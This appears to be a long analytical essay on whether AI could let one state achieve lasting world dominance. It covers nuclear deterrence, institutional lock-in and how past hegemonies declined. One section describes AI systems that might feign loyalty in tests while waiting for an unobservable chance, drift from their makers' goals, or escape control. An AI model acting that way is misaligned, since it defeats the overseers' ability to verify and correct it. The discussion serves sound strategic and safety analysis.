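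In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost rather than physics has kept a disarming strike out of reach. By the mid-2030s, a country whose AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork might build military hardware for a tenth of the present price, while its rival's costs stayed the same. It could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for mobile launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken a government's moral reluctance to order one.

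Pimpale's own figures leave room for doubt about whether AI would make missile defence cheaper than attack. In one illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it has to stop costs $1 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold fall that makes defence cheaper. But the tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

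Even a tenfold fall in costs might be hard to achieve. At the two American launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, production and operations make up between 31% and 51% of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold fall, the remaining costs would also have to drop by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that component prices also consist largely of research and testing costs. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

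Projects on this scale would also warn the rival, which could build more launchers and submarines or try to sabotage the leader's AI before the gap became too large. Winter-Levy points out that some advances would need no construction. If a country's AI suddenly became much better at interpreting the images and signals the country already collected, its rivals might not know. This could create a dangerous period, though existing sensors would still limit what the AI could find, especially in the ocean.

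Such windows opened at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

### Why a first strike might remain a gamble

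In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon complains that many discussions of superintelligence assume it has any power that physics permits. On that assumption, no policy could protect anyone. Fearon instead considers what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It could not predict a decision that a general made by a private coin toss, at least until the order went out. Nor could it reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody had ever carried out.

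Many of the defender's responses would need no advanced AI. A state can put nets over its roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, and play recordings of submarine noise underwater. If AI made submarines detectable throughout the oceans, Fearon notes, large countries could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences would not stop. Fearon allows one exception, AI that could control the minds of an enemy's officers, though such AI would create more serious problems for a country than a weak deterrent.

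An attacker would therefore need great confidence in claims it couldn't check. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether the system had missed a decoy, and then risk American cities on that judgment. A cyberattack on the enemy's command network would also be hard to test, since a trial run might look like the start of a war. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack.

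However, not everyone thinks an attacker would insist on near-certainty. Many academics hold that a few surviving warheads are enough to deter anyone, but American policy has long rested on damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that thought this way and expected to lose its independence if it waited might attack at odds that others would find absurd.

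The argument that a first strike would fail seems much stronger if defenders have months or years to respond than if an intelligence explosion takes only weeks. Even then, the attacker's armed forces would have to adopt the new technology, which usually takes far longer than inventing it. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that such rapid change would make the outcome very uncertain. Attempts to preserve deterrence could also cause an accidental war, for example if a government that feared losing contact with its junior officers gave them the authority to launch.

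### What a surviving deterrent protects

Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, ten times the hundredfold lead considered earlier. Yet the two countries have been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and invading it would be extremely dangerous. If a nuclear power that poor can protect its survival, China or the United States could probably do the same, even if it fell much further behind than is likely soon.

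But a deterrent protects only what the follower values enough to risk its own destruction, which rarely includes trade. It also would not stop the leader's economy from outgrowing the follower's, because no single year of rapid growth would justify a nuclear war. The follower might remain independent for a very long time while losing its influence over almost everything beyond its borders.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against them. A leader might therefore dominate most of the world while a few nuclear states held out. This weakens the now-or-never argument where it is most dangerous, among the states best able to fight a preventive war against an AI leader. Most of these states are nuclear powers, which have the least reason to fear conquest if they don't attack.

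### Keeping a disarmed rival from rebuilding

After a successful first strike, the leader would still have to control a country with scientists, factories and a strong desire for revenge. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its political will. But the United States relied on people to patrol, govern and gather information, while a leader with AGI might have as many loyal AI overseers as it could afford.

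Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) considers an extreme form of surveillance, in which a separate AI system constantly watches each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching a billion people would cost about $88 trillion a year, more than any state could pay. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. After another decade, the annual cost might be between $300 billion, well below what the United States spends on its armed forces, and $15 trillion.

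Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a leader would need to go this far. It might be enough to stop others from building powerful weapons or settling in parts of space beyond its control. Preventing a nuclear power from rearming therefore looks easier than disarming it, provided that the leader's AI overseers remain loyal.

### Preserving an order for a very long time

The larger claim in *AGI and Lock-in* is that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would have to preserve an exact record of its goals, carry them out faithfully, and prevent anything from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues go through the main reasons why states have been unstable in the past and explain how AGI might remove each one:

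| Past source of instability | How AGI might remove it | Why it might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or influence from abroad | A world government would face no foreign states | Some rivals may keep a deterrent |
| Ageing, death and succession | AI officials don't age, and medicine might stop human ageing | Rulers also fall for other reasons |
| New technology that favours new values | A dominant power could control new inventions, and major inventions might eventually run out | The fastest change would come first |
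| Revolt by soldiers or officials | Loyal AI could replace them | The AI might not stay loyal |
| Revolt by the population | Surveillance and overwhelming force could prevent it | A centralised world might be more vulnerable to cyberattack |

The evidence is mixed on how much ending ageing would help a dictatorship last. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators may fall before they grow old, while a regime that survives its founder may change a great deal under the next leader. In that case, ending ageing would do more to preserve the policies of a stable regime than to keep an unstable one in power.

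Preserving a record of the founders' goals seems fairly easy. A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought, so later judges have to guess how they would have decided a new case. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood the founders' intentions and consult it on each new case. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

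Copying would protect the stored mind from damage. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to spread them around the world.

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that a perfect record would be followed. That would require solving the alignment problem, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They think a dominant leader would face a relatively easy version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and its values would only have to be close to the founders' own. The leader could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid everyone else from using faster, less reliable AI.

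Even an AI that began with the right goals might change as it learned. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can alter. If AI values are similar, a system that had spent ten years governing a province might develop goals its makers never intended. The institution could reset its systems frequently, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and have copies with different histories vote on important decisions.

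Voting would remove random errors, but not a change that affected every copy in the same way. Supervision would be harder when a fresh copy rejected the judgment of an experienced one, because the experienced copy's values might have drifted or it might have learned something important. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such cases by forbidding troublesome ideas, or even by halting all work in philosophy and technology. Only a leader without serious rivals could safely do this. If a nuclear-armed follower continued its research, the leader would have to do the same and accept some risk of drift.

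A split in the leading state might free a follower, though drift alone wouldn't if the leader kept its control. Finnveden and colleagues warn that AI systems in different places might slowly diverge and come into conflict if each interpreted the institution's goals for itself. A central interpreter would reduce this risk but could become a single point of failure.

Copies of a human might be even more likely to split. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person could end up fighting each other. Stalin's copies would each want supreme power and distrust the others.

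The argument about disruption assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would pose little danger to it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of one destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AI could survive many of the worst cases. If an eruption blocked out the sun for several years, AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Loyal AI could also outnumber any possible rebels. The main threat left would be an encounter with an alien civilisation, which might be just as strong.

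A survey of known dangers can't show how many unknown ones remain. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift, but they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens. MacAskill adds that surprises should become rarer as forecasts improve and fewer major inventions remain. But the leader would first have to survive the fastest period of invention in history.

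Unless a follower is exceptionally patient, an order that collapsed after 150 years would be almost as bad for it as one that never ended. The follower therefore doesn't need to work out what might happen over a trillion years.

### How a short hold on power might become a long one

A leader could start without the means to rule permanently and build them up over time. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for another 40, and so on. If each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the government would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it would fail eventually. If the chance of failure instead started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Permanence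 in this sense requires the erosion rate to keep falling quickly enough, but not to reach zero. In both versions, the government's risk of failure per year is highest in the first decade.

MacAskill also says rulers might make opposition less likely by designing AI citizens, and perhaps eventually human children, who approved of the regime. He adds that people might choose to fix their own political or religious beliefs so firmly that no evidence could change them. Rulers who didn't age, he says, could enjoy power for much longer, so they would have more to gain from keeping it.

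Another of MacAskill's mechanisms works against dominance by a single state. If territory became much easier to defend than to conquer, as he thinks might be true of distant star systems, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. But rivals could defend their own territory just as easily, so resources might be permanently divided among several powers.

In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Technology could plausibly remove ageing, natural disasters and much of the disorder that limits governments, but he sees less reason to expect it to end competition between societies. Even a government with complete control at home could be attacked from abroad.

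Karnofsky suggests that competition might end if the first state to automate research quickly made several centuries' worth of progress, if the great powers divided up space by agreement, or if settlements there were too easy to defend. Only the first would leave a single state in charge. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, suggests that if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought each other, natural selection might shape the future more than any founder's intentions. Internal stability is therefore much more plausible once a leader has disposed of its rivals.

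Even if an institution could last for millions of years, people might never choose to build one. Finnveden and colleagues stress that they are mostly arguing about feasibility, not likelihood. They allow that perhaps almost no one would want an institution whose goals its founders couldn't later change. MacAskill does think it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects, partly because rulers have so often tried to entrench their power. But he counts many effects that fall well short of one state dominating the others, such as the survival of some of the American founders' values, so his judgment doesn't show how likely permanent dominance is.

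The technology behind lock-in might also make a leader's promises more believable. If a leader could build AI that enforced a constitution for centuries, it could also build AI that enforced a treaty. MacAskill proposes that two countries could align all their military and law-enforcement AI with such a treaty and verify each other's systems. This would be close to the foreclosure guarantee that Patell and Guest describe, passed on from one generation of AI to the next. A follower can't consistently assume that AI will be reliable enough to make its rival's rule permanent but too unreliable to bind that rival to a promise. The follower could still fear that the leader would refuse to sign, or that reliable inspection would come too late.

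### If the leader loses control of its AI

Most of these ways of preserving an order depend on AI that reliably obeys. In 2023, Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people. Methods for aligning and monitoring AI remain imperfect in late 2026. Developers may improve them, but a leader that took power soon would have to rely on AI whose loyalty it couldn't fully verify.

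Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing each AI system's loyalty in simulated crises, which they think testers as capable as the system could make convincing. But a disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a situation that no tester could reproduce, such as one that unfolds over many years. Finnveden and colleagues therefore also rely on tools for reading an AI's internal reasoning. They think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually develop AI transparent enough for this.

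A state racing for dominance may not have that time. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if the system would give a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. Gaining such an advantage would also probably require extremely rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would draw resources away from that work. A leader is therefore most likely to lose control of its AI under the same conditions that would make its rivals easiest to disarm.

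Even if an AI obeyed orders, the people giving them could use it against the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

A government might knowingly accept these risks. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, threatening human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the superintelligence.

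A leader that loses control of its AI won't secure its own dominance, but that wouldn't free the follower. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve alignment, the likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. The follower would then be subject to a power it might be unable to bargain with. Because the leader would suffer the same fate, it has a reason to slow down that it would lack if only its rival stood to lose.

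## Past hegemonies and why they eroded

No state has ever had AI officials, so all the evidence about how dominance ends comes from leading states that had to rely on people. If AI would leave the causes of decline much as they were, a follower might be able to use this evidence to estimate whether the erosion rate is closer to about 0.5% a year or to 5%. Acting early is more than twice as beneficial at the lower rate.

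*The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (Layne, 2006) describes a hegemon as the only great power in its international system, with the will to impose order and enough military and economic superiority that no other state could seriously fight it. Layne, following the political scientist Robert Gilpin, adds that hegemony is a matter of degree, because no state has ever completely controlled an international system. Past hegemons therefore fell short of permanent dominance even at their height.

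### Four ways of losing dominance

Britain lost its industrial lead because other countries caught up. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, and Paul Kennedy reproduced the figures in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987):

| Share of world manufacturing | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
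| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |

British industry grew by about 1.7% a year between 1880 and 1913 on Bairoch's index of total industrial potential, while German industry grew by about 5% a year and American industry by nearly 6%. Population mattered as well as technology. American industrialisation per head was 31% below the British level in 1900, according to Bairoch's figures, which the publisher Macmillan reproduces, but the United States already produced more in total because it had far more people. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives a different series, in which Britain's share of world industrial output fell further, from 31.8% in 1870 to 14.0% in 1913.

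Britain tried to keep its methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of the spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789, and helped build a mill in Rhode Island.

In 1860 Britain manufactured four times as much as the German states. Germany had closed this gap by 1913 without attacking Britain, so a Prussian minister who thought it permanent would have been wrong. But Britain's political power outlasted its industrial lead, and its empire covered more land in 1920 than in 1880.

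Napoleonic France lost its dominance to a coalition. France broke five coalitions between 1792 and 1809, largely by defeating their members one at a time and making peace with them separately. By 1807 it dominated continental Europe. After Napoleon lost most of an army in Russia in 1812, Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden fought together with British money. They won at Leipzig in October 1813 and reached Paris the following March. That same month, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised in the Treaty of Chaumont not to make peace separately.

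French dominance lasted about six years. The coalition that ended it needed members that France could not conquer, and it had them in Britain, protected by its navy, and Russia, protected by the distances an invader had to cross. The allies also had to solve a commitment problem, since each had reason to let the others do the fighting. Weaker states don't automatically unite against a strong one, and the failure of five earlier coalitions shows how hard uniting can be.

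Habsburg Spain took on more commitments than it could pay for. Kennedy calls this "imperial overstretch", meaning that a state's interests and obligations have grown far larger than its power to defend them all at once. Spain around 1600 still had commitments it had made decades earlier, when it was relatively stronger. It had fought France, England, the Ottoman Empire and Dutch rebels, and despite silver from the Americas the crown suspended payments to its bankers in 1557, 1575 and 1596. After the 1575 suspension, unpaid Spanish soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, which helped drive loyal provinces into an alliance with the rebels. Spain recognised Dutch independence in 1648.

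Overstretch is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. In 1987 Kennedy warned that the United States ran the same risk as Spain around 1600 and Britain around 1900, but four years later the Soviet Union collapsed instead.

The Mongol empire broke up over succession. When the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, each claimed the throne and fought a civil war until 1264. Four states emerged, centred on China, Central Asia, Persia and the steppe north of the Black Sea. No outside rival had been strong enough to break up the empire, although the Mamluks of Egypt stopped its advance in 1260.

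The division of the Mongol empire didn't free the peoples it had conquered. Russian princes went on paying tribute to one of the successor states for generations, and Mongol emperors ruled China until 1368. A follower that hopes to outlast its rival therefore needs the rival to split and the successors to become too weak to hold what they inherit.

### Theories of a common pattern

These four declines have little in common on the surface, but some researchers think one process lies beneath most of them. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose that the burden of administration grows until it stops an empire's expansion and then reverses it. In their model, *x* is the empire's territory, *r* is its natural rate of expansion and Ω is the burden:

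x′ = x(r − Ω)

Ω′ = αΩ

The empire grows while the burden is smaller than *r* and shrinks once the burden exceeds it. Roman and colleagues fit the resulting curve to fourteen empires, from the Islamic Caliphate to Nazi Germany. They estimate that Britain's burden grew by about 7% a year (α = 0.07). The country's Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

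The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. A follower would most like to know whether decline is inevitable, and the model assumes that it is, because Ω grows exponentially whatever the empire does. Roman and colleagues also smoothed the data by removing sudden changes, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which they consider implausibly abrupt even though Brazil did become independent in 1822. For China, they continue the Qing empire's series after 1920 with the area of Taiwan, which makes the survival of a huge Chinese state under another government look like a collapse. Military defeat also explains the end of Nazi Germany more simply than the cost of running it does.

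Internal rivalry may also explain why hegemonies eroded. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in the Old World. Each state's population grows until elite positions run out and the state breaks down. About 30% of the simulated states end this way, and their neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all end through internal crisis, because few rivals are big enough to invade them, and they do not last correspondingly longer than small states. If real empires behaved like this, a leader that had eliminated its rivals would still face a serious danger at home.

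Decline may also give little warning. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, measured the size of 168 empires by the number of modern countries each covered. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed at their greatest size until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives but were still large when they collapsed. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* similarly argues that collapse or unrest often comes at the height of a state's power. Its examples include the Persian empire, which faced revolts in Babylonia and Egypt early in the reign of Xerxes, when it was the largest empire yet.

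A follower therefore can't assume that a leader's dominance is secure because the leader is large. For the same reason, the follower can't count on foreseeing when that dominance will end, which makes waiting harder to defend to a frightened public.

### American primacy after 1991

Scholars still disagree about whether American primacy has ended. Layne (1993) predicted that unipolarity, a system with only one great power, would soon lead other states to become great powers and balance against the United States. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) argued that unipolarity would be durable and peaceful.

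Wohlforth's argument depends on how far ahead the strongest state is. If it is only somewhat ahead, a few others can match it by arming and forming alliances. Past a certain threshold, the effort and risk of matching it outweigh anything they could hope to gain. The United States also had an ocean on either side, so a country that armed itself against America would alarm its own neighbours first, and they might arm in response. *Unrest Assured* quotes Wohlforth as expecting no state to rival the United States in any of the underlying elements of power "for many decades". Wohlforth thought the main threat was that the United States might stop involving itself abroad.

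By 2006 Layne accepted that the 1993 prediction had been wrong, and gave three reasons. Other major powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to resist it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had problems at home. And states find it harder to balance an established hegemon than a rising one. This last point supports part of the now-or-never argument, because it suggests that a follower may find it harder to recruit allies after the leader has won.

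Layne still expected American primacy to end, because even states that did not fear an American attack would want enough power to run their own foreign policies. In his view, China was closing the economic and technological gap first and leaving a military build-up for later. He took its talk of a "peaceful rise" as a sign that Chinese leaders feared a preventive American attack before their economy reached its potential.

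Both forecasts now look partly right. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) concede that the United States has become less dominant over 20 years but still place it safely on top. They cite the near-absence of balancing, which shaped great-power relations for centuries. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) compares national power on several dimensions and concludes that China is already a superpower and the system is bipolar. Lind also finds that a challenger can begin a dangerous security competition well before it matches the leading state.

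If Lind is right, American primacy lasted about three decades, longer than Layne first expected and probably shorter than Wohlforth expected. Wohlforth was right that no grand coalition would form, and Layne that a large country could catch up economically while avoiding a confrontation. The American case therefore resembles Britain's more than Napoleon's, but unlike Britain, the United States remains very strong and may now be extending its lead in AI.

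A country can keep its primacy while its share of world output falls. According to Kennedy, the American share of world manufacturing fell from 45% in 1953 to 31.5% in 1980, mainly because other countries were recovering from war and building new factories. The American share of world car production fell from 52% in 1960 to 23% in 1980, even though the United States made slightly more cars in 1980. But the United States was most dominant politically a decade later, when the Soviet Union, its main rival, collapsed.

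### Leads that lasted

The cases so far might suggest that followers need only wait a few decades. The Great Divergence, in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, suggests otherwise. Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, on which Britain in 1900 equals 100, shows how long the gap kept widening:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
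| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 115 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Britain was 25% ahead of China in 1750 and 38 times ahead in 1913. The early figures can only be rough, but the direction is clear. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, China's share of world manufacturing fell from 32.8% in 1750 to 6.2% in 1900, and South Asia's fell from 24.5% to 1.7%.

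Less industrialised countries were late to start catching up with more industrialised ones. Bénétrix's *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* finds that they tended to grow faster in manufacturing per head between 1920 and 1990, and that their industrial growth peaked between 1950 and 1973. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which the richest nations grew more slowly than many developing ones. It also considers whether AI might now cause a second divergence, but its analysis covers today's specialised AI and excludes AGI.

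Germany overtook Britain within about 50 years, while China and India fell further behind for more than a century. Economists dispute the reasons, but Germany could set its own tariffs, run its own schools and direct its own investment. India was under British rule for much of the period, and foreign powers limited China's control over its own trade. A follower's chance of catching up therefore probably depends on keeping its independence as well as on how easily technology spreads. China's position today is much closer to Germany's in the nineteenth century than to India's.

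Some conquered peoples never regained the power they lost. Spanish forces and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire in 1521, and Spain conquered the Inca empire in the following decades. European diseases killed far more people than European soldiers did, so technology explains only part of the outcome. Spain had lost its colonies on the American mainland by the end of the 1820s, but descendants of European settlers took control of most of the new states. In Australia, where British settlement began in 1788, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people now make up about 4% of the population. Many Indigenous peoples have survived, and some have regained land and legal rights, but they have not regained the political control they had before colonization.

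Spain's empire eventually fell, but only three centuries after it conquered the Aztecs and the Incas, and neither people regained power. The third premise of the now-or-never argument, that nobody will reverse the leader's dominance, can therefore be true for a conquered people even if the conquering state later declines.

China's imperial order lasted from 221 BCE to 1912 because a centralised empire was rebuilt after each of several collapses. One period of division lasted from 220 to 589, with only a short reunification. Those who rebuilt the empire included conquerors from outside, such as the Mongols and the Manchus. The order also survived frequent changes of emperor. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg show in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate throughout, with half of them over within 10 years, which is a yearly risk of about 7%. A neighbour that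 waited for one dynasty to fall might therefore have faced another centralised empire under the next.

### How long empires last

The average of 220 years comes from Samuel Arbesman's 2011 study of 41 ancient empires. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* explains that their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. A constant erosion rate would produce this pattern. With a constant rate, an empire that has lasted 200 years is as likely to end in the next year as one that has lasted 20.

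A constant rate also means that dominance can never be literally permanent, though it can last a very long time:

| Chance of lasting at least | If the average is 220 years | If the average is 298 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 96% | 97% |
| 50 years | 80% | 85% |
| 100 years | 63% | 71% |
| 500 years | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 3% |

If empires lasted 220 years on average, half would end within about 152 years, and a few very long-lived ones would raise the average. An empire that had already lasted 300 years could still expect to last another 220.

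Arbesman's sample covers only 3000 BCE to 600 CE and uses dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. Kemp (2024) points out in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the sample omits some empires even within that period, and that Taagepera concentrated on Eurasia.

The 298-year figure comes from Ciliberti's larger sample of 168 empires over five thousand years. The median is 210 years, and an exponential distribution again fits well. A standard statistical test showed no significant departure from that distribution, but the test was less likely to detect one because Ciliberti took the average lifetime from the same data. *Contact Inequality (2020)*, a paper about the likely age of alien civilisations, obtains an average of 336 years from a sample of human civilisations that it describes as neither representative nor unbiased.

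Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) challenge the constant rate in *The vulnerability of aging states*, finding that a state's risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries after it forms and then levels off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they examined 324 states in Kemp's dataset and 291 in another, with similar results. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years and keeps rising (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

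The difference matters for a follower because, if the risk rises over time, the leader is safest in its first decades in power, which count most after discounting. Neither pattern resembles MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which the risk keeps falling. If some empires had reached it, the risk among the oldest survivors should have fallen noticeably. Past rulers tried to entrench themselves, so the lack of such a fall is modest evidence that entrenchment is hard without new technology.

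All these figures depend on what counts as an end. Kemp counts the Roman Republic's change into an empire as an end, as well as coups that merely replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp leaves out two of the five longest-lived states in Ciliberti's sample, Elam and Venice, because their statehood or dates are too uncertain. This dispute hardly affects the reward for acting early, though. At a discount factor of 0.97 and a yearly loss of 30%, the reward is 8.7 for an average lifespan of 298 years and 8.4 for 220 years.

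The larger problem is that an empire can outlast its dominance. Spain kept an overseas empire long after other powers had stopped fearing it. France dominated continental Europe for about six years, the Mongols stayed united for about 55, and American primacy lasted at least three decades and may continue today. If dominance lasts 50 years on average, the erosion rate is 2% a year and the reward falls to about 5.8. This rate is only a rough guess from a few cases, most of which are famous partly because they ended. But it probably fits great powers facing other great powers better than the 0.5% rate based on the lifetimes of empires.

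### Which causes of decline AI would change

Even a well-measured erosion rate would mislead a follower if AI removed the causes behind it. Nobody has data on this, so the entries below are judgments about each cause rather than findings:

| Cause of decline | Past example | Likely effect of advanced AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers catch up | Britain, 1880–1913 | Could weaken or strengthen it | Whether copying speeds up as much as invention |
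| Other states form a coalition | France, 1813–1814 | Weakens it among states without nuclear weapons | Whether nuclear deterrents survive |
| Commitments outgrow revenue | Spain, from the 1550s | Weakens it, if AI makes soldiers and officials cheap | Whether the leader takes on new commitments as fast as it grows |
| Successors divide the state | Mongols, from 1259 | Removes it, if rulers stop ageing and AI stays loyal | Whether AI systems or factions split instead |
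| Administration becomes too costly | Late Qing China, disputed | Weakens or delays it | Whether complexity keeps growing |
| Elites fight over too few positions | The largest simulated empires | Increases resentment but makes revolt harder | Whether the losers control any AI |
| The leader turns away from the world | United States, as Wohlforth feared | Leaves it, though staying involved becomes cheaper | Whether a later government wants to dominate |
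| The leader's own forces take power | Egypt, 1250 | Strengthens it, unless developers solve alignment | Whether anyone could detect disloyal AI |

Egypt's sultans bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, and trained them from boyhood, partly because men with no other ties seemed more loyal than free ones. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the state. A leader who replaced generals with AI might likewise remove one source of disloyalty but create another.

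AI could also reduce the administrative burden without preventing decline. In the model of Roman and colleagues, a sudden tenfold cut in the burden would postpone an empire's decline only until the burden had grown tenfold again, which would take about 33 years at Britain's estimated rate of 7% a year. To prevent decline altogether, AI would have to stop the burden from growing. The model is too speculative to support the exact figure, but the distinction between reducing a burden and stopping its growth also applies to overstretch. Spain's silver made it richer, and its kings used the money to fight more wars.

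Of the causes that eroded past hegemonies, opposing coalitions seem the most likely to be weakened by AI. If Wohlforth is right about a threshold, a large enough AI lead would put the leader far beyond it, and most countries would gain nothing by combining against the leader. But nuclear states might still limit what the leader can do without matching its power. The Napoleonic wars also suggest that one coalition member out of the leader's reach may be enough to keep resistance going.

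### Whether an AI leader would fall like the others

The evidence that every hegemony has fallen is partly circular, which weakens the argument that an AI hegemony would fall too. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that Scheffer's team left out the most recent states, partly because they still exist. Researchers who want complete lifetimes have good reason to do this, but a sample of states that have ended can't show that all states end.

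The team's other reason was that modern states now work in fundamentally different ways. If railways, mass education and nuclear weapons were enough to make the older record doubtful, AGI would presumably make it more doubtful still.

Past hegemons also faced outsiders. Britain could not conquer Napoleon's empire alone, but it could survive and pay others to fight until they won. The United States industrialised beyond British control, and the Mongols were stopped by the Mamluks of Egypt, a country the Mongols never held. Most past hegemons never controlled the whole world, so most of the evidence is about leaders whose rivals still had somewhere to build factories, train armies and find allies. It suggests that an AI leader with independent rivals would eventually lose its dominance, but it is a much weaker guide to a leader that had disarmed all its rivals, because that leader would face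 only the internal causes of decline.

Those who say that AI changes the causes of decline have to show that it changes nearly all of them, because any one can end a hegemony. If the causes are independent and the risks small, the chance that dominance ends in a given year is roughly the sum of the chances from each cause. Suppose the total is 2% a year and AI removes three-quarters of it. Dominance would then last 200 years on average instead of 50, which is still not permanent, and a new cause such as disloyal AI could cancel the improvement.

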